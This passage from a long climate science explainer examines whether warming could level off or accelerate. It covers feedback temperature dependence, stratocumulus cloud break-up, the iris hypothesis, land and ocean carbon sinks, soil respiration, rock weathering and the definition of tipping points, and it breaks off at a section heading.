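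*Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (2026) separates the two effects by fitting a simple model to ten complex ones. Fifty years after emissions end, the delayed response of the ocean has added about 0.2 °C of warming, and the falling CO2 concentration has offset about the same amount. No physical law requires the two effects to cancel, and they may not do so in a hotter world. *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations* (Gibbs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from simulations in which emissions stop at different levels of warming. When they stop at up to about 2 °C, temperatures stay nearly flat afterwards. At higher levels, results vary more between models, and most show continued warming.

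People could also make global temperatures fall. The Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026) describes an estimate by Nathaniel Tarshish and co-authors of what would follow net zero for all greenhouse gases. This goal is stricter than net zero for CO2 because farming would still release some methane and nitrous oxide, and people would have to balance those emissions by removing more CO2 than they emit.

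### The S that is not a path over time

Climate scientists also draw an S-shaped diagram with forcing, rather than time, on the horizontal axis. It shows the temperatures at which a planet's energy budget can balance. In the classic example, a bright, ice-covered planet and a dark, temperate one can both be in balance under the same sun.

A rough calculation shows how. The temperate Earth absorbs about 240 of the 340 watts of sunlight that reach each square metre. Suppose that ice covered the whole planet and reflected 60% of the light. The Earth would then absorb only 136 watts. The Planck response, water vapour and lapse rate together change the heat it sheds by about 1.9 watts per degree, so it would have to cool by roughly 54 °C to balance its budget again. That puts the average surface temperature near −39 °C, cold enough to keep the ice. (Stretching today's feedbacks over 54 degrees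 is crude, but the frozen state does not depend on the exact figure.)

An unstable third balance, with ice over part of the planet, lies between these two climates. A little cooling lets the ice spread, which cools the planet further, and a little warming shrinks the ice and leads to more warming. On the diagram, the temperate and frozen climates form the upper and lower arms of the S, and the unstable balance forms the part that folds back between them.

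If the forcing falls slowly, a temperate planet moves down the upper arm until the arm ends, then drops to the lower one and freezes. Restoring the earlier forcing does not thaw it, because the frozen state is also stable at that forcing. The planet thaws only when the forcing rises to the end of the lower arm. Chavez, Rombouts and Ghil (2026), in *A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism*, recall that simple energy balance models predicted this "deep freeze" before geochemists found evidence of snowball Earth in ancient rocks.

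The temperature drop traces an upside-down S over time. Cooling accelerates while ice spreads, then slows when no open water remains to freeze. As in the S-curve argument, the feedback uses up its supply, and the planet's temperature levels off at −39 °C.

Chavez and colleagues look for a similar jump in the opposite direction. Their model tracks average temperature, carbon and the condition of vegetation in four equations. Under very high emissions, it tips into a stable climate about 10 °C hotter than today's because algae darken the ice on land and plants that cannot adapt to the heat absorb less carbon. The model reproduces the temperature record since 1880 better than most of the 42 complex models they compared it with, but that record contains no such jump, so a good fit to it cannot show that the jump is real.

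### Feedbacks that change with temperature

The energy balance equation treats λ as constant. To find out what happens when it is not, Bloch-Johnson, Pierrehumbert and Abbot (2015), in *Feedback temperature dependence determines the risk of high warming*, added one term:

N = F + λΔT + aΔT²

λ is now the feedback parameter of the pre-industrial climate, and a measures how it changes with warming. At a warming of ΔT, each further degree changes the imbalance by λ + 2aΔT. If a is negative, the climate becomes more stable as it warms. If a is positive, it becomes less stable. Setting N to zero gives the equation for the eventual warming, −F = λΔT + aΔT².

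The S-curve argument works only if *a* is negative, or soon becomes negative. Some processes do make *a* more negative. The Planck response strengthens as the world warms and contributes about −0.02 to *a* (in watts per square metre per degree squared), and the reflectivity feedback weakens as snow and ice disappear. But the water vapour feedback strengthens with warming, and in one calculation the combined contribution of water vapour, the lapse rate and the Planck response was about +0.05.

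Stabilizing feedbacks can run out too, not just amplifying ones. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Climate sensitivity increases under higher CO2 levels due to feedback temperature dependence*, point to the model CESM2, in which the shift from ice clouds to brighter liquid ones restrains warming only until little cloud ice is left to convert. Warming then speeds up relative to CO2 because that restraint is gone. Extra CO2 also weakens the Planck response a little by blocking more of the wavelengths at which the surface radiates to space. Not every feedback weakens, and the weakening of those that do can make the climate less stable.

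The warming caused by an amplifying feedback remains after the feedback is exhausted. Once the sea ice has gone, for example, its loss cannot amplify further warming, but the dark water continues to absorb the sunlight that the ice would have reflected.

When a is positive, the imbalance falls at first, reaches a minimum and then rises again. The minimum comes at a warming of −λ/(2a), and the imbalance there is F − λ²/(4a). If that number is above zero, the planet never finds a balance. This happens when:

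λ² < 4aF

The temperature in this equation would then rise forever, which is impossible. Bloch-Johnson and colleagues call this a "quadratic runaway" and treat it as a sign that the equation omits something important. Processes represented by higher powers of ΔT must eventually stop the warming. They might do so early enough to prevent a runaway, or only after a jump of many degrees.

### Two nearly identical planets

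An example from the 2015 paper has λ = −1.17 and a = 0.058, the highest value of a in any of its models. After one doubling of CO2 (F = 3.71), the equation gives an eventual warming of about 3.9 °C. (The paper's text gives 3.4 °C, which does not follow from these inputs.) With a constant λ, the warming would be 3.2 °C.

A second doubling raises F to 7.42. A constant λ would give 6.3 °C of warming, but λ² (1.37) is less than 4aF (1.72), so the condition for a quadratic runaway holds. The imbalance shrinks to about 1.5 watts per square metre at 10 °C of warming and then grows.

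Adding a stabilising term, −bΔT³, shows where such a planet might stop warming. The term is tiny at first and dominates at high temperatures. It is not in the paper, and the values of b here are purely illustrative. The table shows the planet's energy imbalance at each level of warming, in watts per square metre.

| Warming (°C) | No stabilising term | b = 0.0009 | b = 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.42 | 7.42 | 7.42 |
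| 5 | 3.02 | 2.91 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 1.52 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 14.3 | 2.55 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 7.22 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 34 | 34.69 | −0.69 | 3.24 |
| 44 | 68.23 | −8.44 | 0.08 |

With b at 0.0009, the imbalance reaches zero at 13.3 °C and the warming stops. A second stable climate exists at 31.4 °C, but the planet reaches it only if something warms it past about 20 °C.

With b at 0.0008, the imbalance falls to 0.21 after 14.3 °C of warming but does not reach zero. The planet is warming at about a thirty-fifth of its original speed at that point, and an observer would reasonably conclude that the warming was leveling off. But the imbalance grows again, and warming speeds up until the planet is 34 °C hotter than at the start, then slows and stops at 44.1 °C. From the near-stall onwards, the temperature follows an S-curve.

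After one doubling of CO2, these two planets would differ by less than 0.01 °C. Nobody could tell them apart from thermometer records of a moderately warmer world, yet one ends up about 31 °C hotter than the other. The example shows that a slowdown in warming is weak evidence of a limit, though it can't be used to estimate how likely either outcome is on Earth. Even the lower plateau, at 13 °C, is far above any warming that governments are planning for.

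### How strongly λ changes in climate models

How much this matters for the Earth depends on the value of a. In 2015, Bloch-Johnson and colleagues estimated it from five climate models that other researchers had run to equilibrium at several levels of CO2, and got values from about −0.04 to +0.06. For λ they used a range of −1.78 to −0.79. If λ is −0.79, an a of 0.042 would put the planet at the edge of a quadratic runaway after one doubling of CO2. Most of the five models were far from that point because they had a strongly negative λ, a small or negative a, or both.

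The exception was ECHAM6, an atmosphere model from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. Its third doubling of CO2 caused about as much warming as the first two combined. Bloch-Johnson and colleagues fitted their equation to its results for up to four doublings, and the fit predicted that the model would not reach equilibrium after a fifth, at more than 8,000 ppm. The actual run followed the predicted curve, warming until the model crashed for reasons that remain unclear. At such an extreme concentration, the crash may reflect a fault in the program as much as the physics of the climate.

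Modellers usually discard runs that don't regain stability, which could make the published models look more stable than they should. In one set of experiments with a Japanese model, a fifth of the versions had not regained stability 70 years after a doubling of CO2, and the researchers left them out. However, a weak λ and a positive a may rarely occur together in nature. For example, if λ is weak because low clouds thin rapidly as the planet warms, those clouds will eventually run out, which lowers a.

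Bloch-Johnson and colleagues then recalculated the chance that quadrupling CO2 would eventually cause more than 8 °C of warming, using three earlier estimates of λ based on observations and several assumptions about a. Depending on the assumption, the chance ranged from 2% to 13% with Lewis and Curry's 2014 estimate, from 1% to 20% with Otto and colleagues' 2013 estimate, and from 11% to 61% with Murphy and colleagues' 2009 estimate. Changing the assumption about a barely moved the middle of each distribution.

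These percentages show how much the risk of high warming depends on a, which can barely be estimated from past warming. They should not be read as current odds, because all three estimates are more than a decade old. The risk went up even when positive and negative values of a were equally likely, because a positive a raises warming more than an equally large negative a lowers it. With λ at −1.17 and CO2 quadrupled, an a of +0.03 raises the eventual warming from 6.3 to 8.0 °C, while an a of −0.03 lowers it only to 5.6 °C.

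The 2021 study tested the idea on 14 models of the ocean and atmosphere, at between half and eight times the pre-industrial CO2 concentration. In 13 of them, the warming per doubling increased with the concentration. On average, quadrupling CO2 caused at least 1 °C more warming than twice the warming from a doubling. Changes in feedbacks with temperature explained 69% of the average increase in sensitivity. In ten models, the net feedback became more positive as the temperature rose, mainly because the water vapour feedback strengthened. Differences in clouds explained why some models changed much more than others. The average value of a, the 2015 paper's measure of how feedbacks depend on temperature, was about 0.015, a quarter of the value in the two-planet example.

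At eight times the pre-industrial CO2, the fitted equations predicted a quadratic runaway in four of the models, and at least 3 °C more warming in six than if their feedbacks had not changed with temperature. One model, FAMOUS, appeared to become unstable at only four times the pre-industrial level. Many of the simulations lasted just 150 years, so Bloch-Johnson and colleagues had to extrapolate to the final temperature, which they think may understate the changes in sensitivity. The average model gives no reason to expect a jump after one or two doublings. But results from nearly all the models contradict the expectation that feedbacks fade as the world warms, at least over the range of CO2 that people could produce.

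### The break-up of stratocumulus clouds

The best-known physical mechanism that might cause a jump in warming involves stratocumulus, which are low, flat sheets of cloud. They cover about a fifth of the low-latitude oceans and reflect 30 to 60% of the sunlight that hits them. In 2019 Tapio Schneider and two colleagues at the California Institute of Technology simulated how rising CO2 affects these clouds. Global climate models simulate them poorly because the models divide the atmosphere into blocks tens of kilometres wide, while the air motions that sustain the clouds are often only tens of metres across. Schneider's team simulated these motions directly over a small patch of subtropical ocean and linked the patch to a simple model of the tropics.

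Stratocumulus clouds depend on losing heat from their tops, which radiate to space through the dry air above. The cooled air sinks and stirs the layer below, bringing moisture up from the sea. When CO2 and water vapour build up overhead, they emit more infrared radiation down to the cloud tops. In the simulation, the net heat loss fell from 74 watts per square metre at 400 ppm of CO2 to 62 at 1,200 ppm. Just above that concentration, the stirring became too weak to reach the surface. The cloud sheet lost its supply of moisture and broke up into scattered clouds. Sunlight then warmed the sea, which put still more vapour into the air.

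*Extreme CO2 levels could trigger clouds ‘tipping point’* (Hausfather, 2019) reports that the break-up of the clouds added about 8 °C to global warming and 10 °C in the subtropics. The CO2 itself added about another 5 °C. The clouds re-formed only when CO2 fell below 300 ppm, less than today's concentration.

Schneider's team supported the global figure with a short calculation. Stratocumulus clouds over the subtropical oceans cover about 6.5% of the Earth's surface, and where they give way to scattered clouds, the planet absorbs about 100 more watts per square metre. Averaged over the globe, that is 6.5 watts per square metre. The team multiplied this by 1.2 °C per watt per square metre, the response of a fairly sensitive climate model, to get 8 °C of warming. With λ at −1.3, the same loss of cloud would cause about 5 °C.

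With either figure, warming follows the kind of S-curve described in the argument. Warming accelerates, the clouds disappear, and the temperature levels off some 10 to 13 °C above the pre-industrial level.

The threshold is much less certain than the mechanism. As the world warms, the slow sinking of air over the subtropics should weaken, which lifts the cloud tops and helps the clouds survive. When Schneider's team included a strong version of this effect, the clouds lasted until about 2,200 ppm and came back below 1,900 ppm, so the change was far easier to reverse. The model also used a single patch of ocean to represent every stratocumulus region on Earth. Real regions would probably reach the threshold at different times, which would make the jump more gradual. The NASA climate scientist Kate Marvel said that the result "doesn't merit freaking out", and Dessler told Hausfather that it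 deserved "low confidence" until other groups reproduced it.

Later work has reproduced the cloud break-up, though at higher CO2 concentrations. *Simulations show radiation changes cause sea-covering clouds to break up* (2020) reports that the clouds broke up at 1,700 ppm in a follow-up simulation that isolated the effect of CO2 on infrared radiation. In *Exploring subtropical stratocumulus multiple equilibria using a mixed-layer model*, Salazar and Tziperman (2022) used a much simpler model, in which the clouds broke up at about 1,750 ppm and returned when CO2 fell below 500 ppm.

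Salazar and Tziperman's model needed little computing, so they could switch processes off one at a time. When they kept the air above the clouds from becoming more opaque, the clouds survived even at 10,000 ppm, which supports the basic mechanism. But Schneider's team had considered two feedbacks crucial, the warming of the sea under thinner cloud and the increase in water vapour, and the clouds still broke up abruptly without either of them, though removing the water vapour feedback more than doubled the CO2 threshold. If the simple model is right, the break-up is more like crossing a CO2 threshold than a feedback that gathers speed. The threshold also moved by nearly 2,000 ppm when they doubled the rate at which the clouds mix with the dry air above them, or changed the timescale of drizzle tenfold. Neither quantity is well known, so the agreement between 1,700 and 1,750 ppm may be partly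 luck.

All of these thresholds are far above today's concentration. Scientific American's *Clouds May Hold the Key to Future Warming* gives about 1,000 ppm as the probable level at the end of this century if nobody acts to limit emissions. A scenario with a huge expansion of coal reaches about 1,100 ppm by 2100. Hausfather expects that any concerted effort to cut emissions would keep the world below the threshold, even if it fell well short of the Paris Agreement's goals.

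## Processes that hold warming back

The best case for a natural limit to warming rests on processes that scientists can already observe. Land and ocean absorb about half of the CO2 that people emit. Some high clouds shrink as the air warms, which lets more heat escape. Over geological time, the weathering of rock takes CO2 out of the air. Whether any of these could level off warming within a few human lifetimes depends on its strength, its speed and whether heat weakens it. (The Planck response and the logarithmic forcing of CO2 hold warming back too, but standard forecasts already include both.)

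### The iris hypothesis

Clouds form and disappear within hours, so a stabilising cloud feedback would act almost at once. In 2001 Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed one with two colleagues at NASA. Tall tropical storms leave broad sheets of icy cloud, which trap heat. Lindzen's team suggested that storms in warmer air turn more of their moisture into rain and leave less to spread out as ice. The cloud sheets would then shrink and let more heat escape, a little like the iris of an eye adjusting to the light.

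In 20 months of satellite images of the western Pacific, the team found that, for a given amount of storm activity, the area of high cloud fell by about 22% for each degree that the sea beneath was warmer. They estimated that this could contribute −1.1 to the climate's gain. Added to the present gain of about 0.6, an iris of that strength would bring the total to −0.5 and by itself limit the warming from a doubling of CO2 to 1.2/1.5, or 0.8 °C.

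Critics tested the claim within a year. Dennis Hartmann and Marc Michelsen argued that the correlation came from changes in subtropical cloud far from the storms, and so was not evidence that storm clouds were shrinking. Bing Lin and colleagues used satellite measurements of the sunlight and heat leaving the tropics, and found that the storm clouds reflected much more sunlight than Lindzen's team had assumed, so losing them would, if anything, warm the planet slightly.

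Later research has supported the shrinkage but not the strong cooling. In *Recent Cloud Controlling Factor Analyses Indicate Higher Climate Sensitivity*, Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026) used satellite records from 2002 to 2023 to estimate how clouds vary with conditions such as surface temperature, humidity and wind. They then applied those relationships to the conditions that 46 climate models project after a quadrupling of CO2. An earlier study by Wilson Kemsley's group, using the same method, found that high cloud shrinks more than most models simulate. The shrinkage lets much more heat escape but also lets in much more sunlight, and the two effects nearly cancel.

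The 2026 estimate for high clouds as a whole, which also rise as the air warms, is +0.12 watts per square metre per degree, with a 90% range from −0.12 to +0.36. Lindzen's −1.1 would correspond to about −3.5 in the same units. The method behind the 2026 estimate assumes that relationships in today's climate also hold in a much warmer one, but that assumption would have to be badly wrong for an effect so far outside the range to be real.

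### How land and ocean absorb carbon

The case that carbon sinks hold warming back is much stronger. *Emerging climate impact on carbon sinks in a consolidated carbon budget* (Friedlingstein, Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) estimates where the carbon from human emissions went between 2014 and 2023. The table also includes figures for 2025 from *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, the latest edition of an annual accounting by a large international team. Amounts are in billions of tonnes of carbon a year.

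| Flow of carbon | 2014–2023 average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from fossil fuels and cement | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| Emissions from deforestation and other land-use change | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Uptake by the ocean | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Uptake by land | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Increase in the air | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The columns do not balance exactly because researchers estimate most of the flows separately. Over the decade, the two sinks took up 53% of emissions. Without them, the CO2 concentration would have risen by about 5.1 ppm a year instead of 2.4.

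The ocean absorbs CO2 because the air now contains more of it than would be in balance with the surface water. Most of the dissolved gas reacts with carbonate ions to form bicarbonate, which cannot escape into the air, so more CO2 can dissolve. The reaction uses up carbonate, so over time the water can take in less additional CO2. Warm water also holds less gas than cold water. Uptake is slow mainly because ocean circulation takes centuries to carry carbon into the deep ocean.

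On land, extra CO2 speeds up photosynthesis, an effect known as CO2 fertilisation. Plants can also keep the pores in their leaves narrower and so lose less water. Faster photosynthesis stores carbon only if the carbon ends up in wood or soil that lasts, and this requires nitrogen, phosphorus and water.

Researchers have tested this outdoors by surrounding patches of forest with pipes that release CO2. In 2005 Richard Norby and colleagues reported on four such experiments, mostly in young, fast-growing stands. Raising CO2 to about 550 ppm increased plant growth by 23%. At one of the four sites, a sweetgum plantation in Tennessee, the increase had dropped to 9% by 2008 as nitrogen ran short. A mature eucalyptus forest in Australia, on soil poor in phosphorus, took in 12% more carbon but grew no more wood. Most of the extra carbon returned to the air, much of it through the soil. In a mature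 English oak forest, wood production rose by about 10% over seven years. Extra CO2 can therefore make forests grow faster, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the soil and the age of the forest.

Both sinks limit warming by reducing the forcing. They cannot stop CO2 from rising while people keep emitting it at close to today's rate, because about half of each year's emissions stay in the air. Forecasts already account for the sinks, because the IPCC's ratio of warming to emissions counts all the carbon that people emit, including what the sinks then remove. Someone who expects the sinks to lower that ratio would need evidence that they will become stronger than they are in the models.

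### Whether the land sink is weakening

Climate change has already made the land and ocean carbon sinks smaller than they would otherwise be. Friedlingstein and colleagues compared simulations that included observed changes in both CO2 and climate with simulations in which only CO2 changed. Rising CO2 alone would have produced a land sink of 3.6 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2014–2023. Climate change reduced the land sink by 23% and the ocean sink by 6%. The land reduction is very uncertain, at 0.8 ± 0.9 billion tonnes a year, but the total reduction since 1960 is better constrained, at 30 ± 6 billion tonnes for land and ocean together.

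That total is less than three years of current emissions. It accounts for 8.3 ppm of CO2, or 8% of the increase since 1960. Under the logarithmic formula, 8.3 ppm adds about 0.1 watts per square metre of forcing, which would eventually cause a little under 0.1 °C of warming. This feedback has been small so far, but it amplifies warming instead of limiting it. Friedlingstein and colleagues find the largest losses in the tropics, where climate change and deforestation together have turned the forests of Southeast Asia and large parts of South America from sinks into sources of CO2.

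The land sink may have stopped growing, even though rising CO2 should make it grow by fertilising plants. A study led by the Scripps Institution of Oceanography found that ocean uptake has increased since 1990 while net land uptake has not, as Fimbres Wood (2026) describes in *New Study Shows Ocean Taking Up Growing Share of Carbon Emissions*. The study used decades of atmospheric measurements, according to Environmental News Network's *Ocean Carbon Sink Strengthens While Land Carbon Sink Stalls New Study Finds* (2026).

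"Net" here means after subtracting emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes. Friedlingstein and colleagues estimate that those emissions have fallen by 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon per decade since the late 1990s. If that is right and net uptake has stayed flat, the natural sink must have shrunk slightly. This inference is weak because the uncertainty in net land uptake is several times larger than the fall in emissions.

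Scientists can check the split between land and ocean by measuring oxygen in the air, because plants release oxygen when they absorb CO2 but seawater does not when CO2 dissolves in it. Oxygen measurements put net land uptake in 2014–2023 at 1.0 ± 0.8 billion tonnes a year, compared with 1.4 in the revised carbon budget and 2.1 in the previous one. About four-fifths of the land revision came from correcting an error in the vegetation models, which had assumed that forests still covered as much land as in 1700. *The weak land carbon sink hypothesis* (Randerson, Li and colleagues, 2025) also questions the strong net sink in past assessments, partly by comparing it with satellite records of plant biomass.

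A single year is weak evidence of the trend. In 2024, during and after an El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that brings heat and drought to many forests), the atmosphere gained 8.0 billion tonnes of carbon. In 2025 it gained 4.4 billion, although fossil emissions had risen by 1.2%. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the land sink of 2025 was the largest on record and that the present El Niño should weaken it again in 2027. The Global Carbon Project, which produced the figures, is more cautious. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* describes a return to former levels after a severe weakening.

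Researchers also disagree about the ocean. The news site Reccessary, reporting on the previous year's budget, describes the ocean sink as roughly stagnant since 2016 because of climate variability and marine heatwaves. This need not contradict the Scripps result, because a sink could stop growing for a decade and still be larger than it was in 1990. But *Global Carbon Budget 2026* reports that its methods give different results for the size and trend of the ocean sink. None of these estimates indicates that the sinks are about to collapse or that they are strengthening fast enough to level off CO2 while emissions continue.

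### When warmer soils release carbon

Soil microbes release CO2 as they break down dead plant matter, and they work faster in warmer soil. The added CO2 warms the planet, which speeds up the microbes further. Plants and the ocean counter this loop by absorbing more carbon as CO2 rises. The loop could in principle add CO2 faster than they absorb it, and CO2 would then keep rising even without human emissions.

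Peter Cox and colleagues drew attention to the danger in 2000 with a climate model in which respiration overtook fertilisation in the middle of this century and the land became a source of CO2. That accelerated the warming considerably, but the gain of the loop stayed below 1. In 2006 Cox's group found that a runaway would require either a climate unrealistically sensitive to CO2 or respiration unrealistically sensitive to heat, for example increasing at least sixfold for every 10 °C of warming.

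Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2025) revisited the problem in *Conditions for instability in the climate–carbon cycle system* because some newer climate models have an ECS of up to 6 °C, which makes an instability more likely, and because the 2006 analysis had crudely assumed that the ocean instantly absorbs a fixed share of any extra CO2. Cox is also an author of the new study.

Clarke and colleagues list the standard settings of a simple climate model in a preprint. The model tracks heat in two layers and carbon in the air, the land and two layers of ocean. Before industrialisation, the land holds 1,630 billion tonnes of carbon, plants add 65 billion tonnes a year and respiration removes the same amount. Respiration doubles for every 10 °C of warming on land, and the land warms 1.3 times as much as the globe. One degree of global warming therefore raises respiration by about 9%, or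 6 billion tonnes of carbon a year, which is more than half of current human emissions. The release shrinks as the soil loses carbon. If nothing else changed, the land would eventually lose about 140 billion tonnes.

Researchers tested whether the pre-industrial climate is stable by adding 20 ppm of CO2 and simulating the next 50,000 years. With an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of 3 or 6 °C, the extra CO2 gradually disappeared. With an ECS of 12 °C, the disturbance grew into a huge, slow oscillation. Soils released carbon until little was left. Respiration then fell, plants growing in CO2-rich air rebuilt the soil carbon, and the cycle started again.

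The boundary between the two outcomes is an ECS of 10.9 °C, far above the IPCC's 90% range of 2 to 5 °C. Without CO2 fertilisation, the boundary falls to just under 6 °C. Clarke and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for the boundary. Its destabilising side is essentially the sensitivity of temperature to CO2 multiplied by the sensitivity of respiration to temperature. Its stabilising side includes the strength of fertilisation, the ratio of carbon in the air to carbon on land, and the speed at which the ocean takes up carbon.

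They checked the result with JULES, a detailed model of the world's vegetation and soils, coupled to a simplified climate and ocean. They added 2 ppm of CO2 and ran 13 simulations of 5,000 years, each with a different ECS. The disturbance died away unless ECS exceeded 10.9 ± 0.6 °C, above which it grew. This closely matches the earlier result, though the two models are not fully independent because they represent soil respiration in similar ways.

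The study also found that more CO2 makes the system more stable. Respiration rises in proportion to the carbon on land, but each added tonne of CO2 causes less warming as the concentration grows. At the 190 ppm of the last ice age, a climate without fertilisation would be unstable above an ECS of about 4.5 °C. In 2006 Cox's group had concluded the opposite, because fertilisation saturates at high CO2. It saturates in the new model too, but the model's more realistic ocean more than offsets the effect. Human emissions are therefore unlikely to set off this instability.

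A stable system can still lose a lot of carbon. The simple model's equations show this when CO2 is held at a higher level for long enough that the land adjusts. With an ECS of 3 °C, a doubling of CO2 makes plants grow 38% faster and soils respire 31% faster for a given store of carbon, so the land ends up with about 80 billion tonnes more carbon than before industrialisation. A second doubling leaves it with about 20 billion tonnes less than before industrialisation. If the ECS is above about 3.5 °C, even the first doubling causes a net loss. The land can therefore stop limiting warming well within the range in which Clarke and colleagues call the system stable.

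Both models have important limits, and two simplifications make the simple one look more stable than it should. It ignores how heat affects plant growth and the amount of CO2 seawater can hold. It also gives the ocean an unrealistically high alkalinity, a measure of its capacity to absorb CO2, because a realistic value would not reproduce past uptake. It treats all carbon on land as one store, so it cannot represent permafrost thaw. The model leaves out geological processes and is valid only for up to a few thousand years, so the 50,000-year oscillation is an illustration and not a prediction.

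JULES avoids several of these simplifications, but 5,000 simulated years were too few to show where an unstable climate would end up. Clarke and colleagues also could not rule out that the apparent runaway growth was the start of an oscillation that would later die down. Most standard experiments with larger climate models cannot resolve this, because modellers set the CO2 concentration in advance, so CO2 released by respiration cannot add to the warming.

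### Whether soils and plants adjust

These results assume that soil respiration doubles with every 10 °C of warming, however long the soil has been warm. If it tripled instead, the critical ECS at low CO2 would fall close to the values in current climate models, even with fairly strong fertilisation. If microbes adapted to the heat and their respiration slowed again, the feedback would be weaker.

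Early evidence favoured acclimatisation. In 2001 Yiqi Luo and colleagues reported that soil respiration in an Oklahoma prairie became less sensitive to temperature after they warmed the plots by about 2 °C. But respiration can also decline because microbes have used up the carbon that is easiest to digest. It is hard to tell which has happened by measuring the CO2 leaving the soil. The difference matters because acclimatised microbes leave carbon in the soil, whereas depletion means the easily digested carbon has already been lost.

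A 26-year experiment at Harvard Forest in Massachusetts shows that a few years of data on soil carbon can be misleading. Jerry Melillo and colleagues used buried heating cables to keep the soil 5 °C warmer than its surroundings. Carbon losses were high for the first decade, then stopped for several years, as if the soil had adjusted. They resumed while the microbial community changed, and later paused again. By the end, the heated plots had lost 17% of the carbon in the top 60 centimetres of soil.

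Experiments elsewhere also show little sign of general acclimatisation. In 2016 Joanna Carey and colleagues combined 27 warming experiments from nine types of ecosystem and found that respiration responded to temperature in much the same way in heated and unheated soil, except in deserts and northern conifer forests. Respiration levelled off and then fell once the soil was hotter than about 25 °C. But in a tropical forest in Panama, where the soil was already around that temperature, Andrew Nottingham and colleagues found that 4 °C of warming raised CO2 emissions from the soil by 55% over two years. Most of these experiments were far shorter than the decades over which soils would have to adjust.

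Plants can adapt to warming by limiting the rise in their respiration. Peter Reich and colleagues warmed young trees of ten North American species by 3.4 °C for several years. The trees' leaves respired only 5% more than those of unwarmed trees, rather than the 23% more expected from their short-term response to heat. This adaptation reduces carbon losses, but it doesn't protect trees from drought or fire, or make their wood last longer.

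Whole forests adjust more slowly, because trees live for decades or centuries and their seeds usually travel only short distances. In 2020, Wannes Hubau and colleagues published measurements of trees in undisturbed tropical forests showing that the Amazon's carbon uptake has declined since the 1990s, as faster growth was followed by more tree deaths. African forests maintained their uptake for longer. If ecosystems were adapting fast enough to preserve the sinks, the Amazon's uptake should have recovered. Individual plants can adjust within a season, but carbon storage depends on how long trees survive and how fast soils decay, and the evidence for rapid adaptation in these processes is weak.

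### The rock weathering thermostat

The weathering of silicate rocks is the one carbon sink that heat strengthens and that has no practical limit on its capacity. CO2 dissolves in rain to form a weak acid, which slowly breaks down the rock. Rivers carry the dissolved calcium and carbon to the sea, where shell-building organisms turn them into limestone. In simplified form, the overall reaction is:

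CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

Weathering speeds up in a warmer and wetter climate, so it removes more CO2 and cools the planet. In a cold climate it slows down, and CO2 from volcanoes builds up. In 1981 James Walker, Paul Hays and James Kasting proposed that this feedback has kept the Earth habitable for billions of years while the sun grew brighter.

Silicate weathering limits the warming from a pulse of CO2, but it works so slowly that it has almost no effect on how hot the next few centuries become. It buries roughly 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon a year, less than a hundredth of what people emit. The air now holds about 310 billion tonnes more carbon than before industrialisation. If warming made weathering 10% faster, it would remove an extra 0.01 billion tonnes a year, and at that rate removing the excess would take about 31,000 years. The real time is longer, because the ocean would release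 some of the CO2 it had absorbed and because weathering slows as the planet cools. Common estimates of the full adjustment time are 100,000 years or more.

The carbon cycle can also overshoot when it counteracts warming. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Dominik Hülse and Andy Ridgwell showed that other parts of the cycle can "out-compete" silicate weathering and cause significant cooling. In their model, a warmer climate washes more phosphorus off the land, which fertilises plankton in the sea. When the plankton die, some of their carbon sinks and ends up in the sediment. The rest decays, which uses up oxygen in the water. Sediments under oxygen-poor water release phosphorus back into the sea instead of retaining it, and this feeds more plankton, so more carbon is buried.

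This loop can continue after the original warming has gone, pulling CO2 below its starting level and, in some simulations, cooling the planet enough for an ice age. This overshoot is strongest when the air contains less oxygen than it does now, as in parts of the distant past, so a future overshoot should be milder. It would also take on the order of 100,000 years to develop, far too long to offset the warming people are causing now.

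## What tipping points add to warming

Once warming has changed some parts of the Earth system enough, they keep changing even if the warming stops. An ice sheet that has lost enough height keeps melting, and a rainforest that has lost enough trees can dry itself out. The Hothouse Earth hypothesis holds that several such changes could trigger one another and heat the planet long after people had cut emissions. Whether that could happen depends largely on how much warming each change would add.

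### What counts as a tipping point

In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) count a change in part of the climate system as a tipping point if it becomes self-perpetuating beyond some threshold of warming and has substantial and widespread effects. A change is self-perpetuating when a feedback loop inside that part of the system temporarily reaches a gain of 1, so each round of change causes another at least as large.

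A tipping point is therefore a runaway feedback within one part of the climate system. It need not cause runaway warming of the whole planet, because the feedback loop may involve only the height of an ice sheet or the rainfall over a forest. Global warming sustains itself only if the feedback gain of the whole climate reaches 1.

Most positive feedbacks never reach that point, even locally. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice speeds up further melting, for example, but the ice has shrunk in proportion to total emissions and would probably stop shrinking if the warming stopped. Armstrong McKay and colleagues call this a "threshold-free" feedback. They also apply the term to methane hydrates, ice-like deposits that hold methane under the sea floor. Individual deposits may tip, but at different temperatures, so the total release grows roughly in proportion to the warming.

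A change can be irreversible without being a tipping point. The ocean's warming is irreversible on human timescales but has no critical threshold. Tipping points can be reversible in principle, though most are not in practice. Greenland, for example, grows a full ice sheet only when the world is less than about 0.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, but an existing ice sheet can survive well above that. In the range where an ice sheet can survive but not fully form, Greenland can be icy or largely bare depending on its past, much as the same sunlight can support a temperate or a frozen Earth. Tipping can also be slow, and for ice sheets it takes thousands of years.

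Giving each system a single threshold temperature is also a simplification. *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that tip because conditions change too quickly for them to adjust, even below the usual threshold. The Atlantic's overturning circulation may be one of them. A random shock can also tip a system, as when a marine heatwave kills a coral reef that could have tolerated the average temperature.

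### The main candidates

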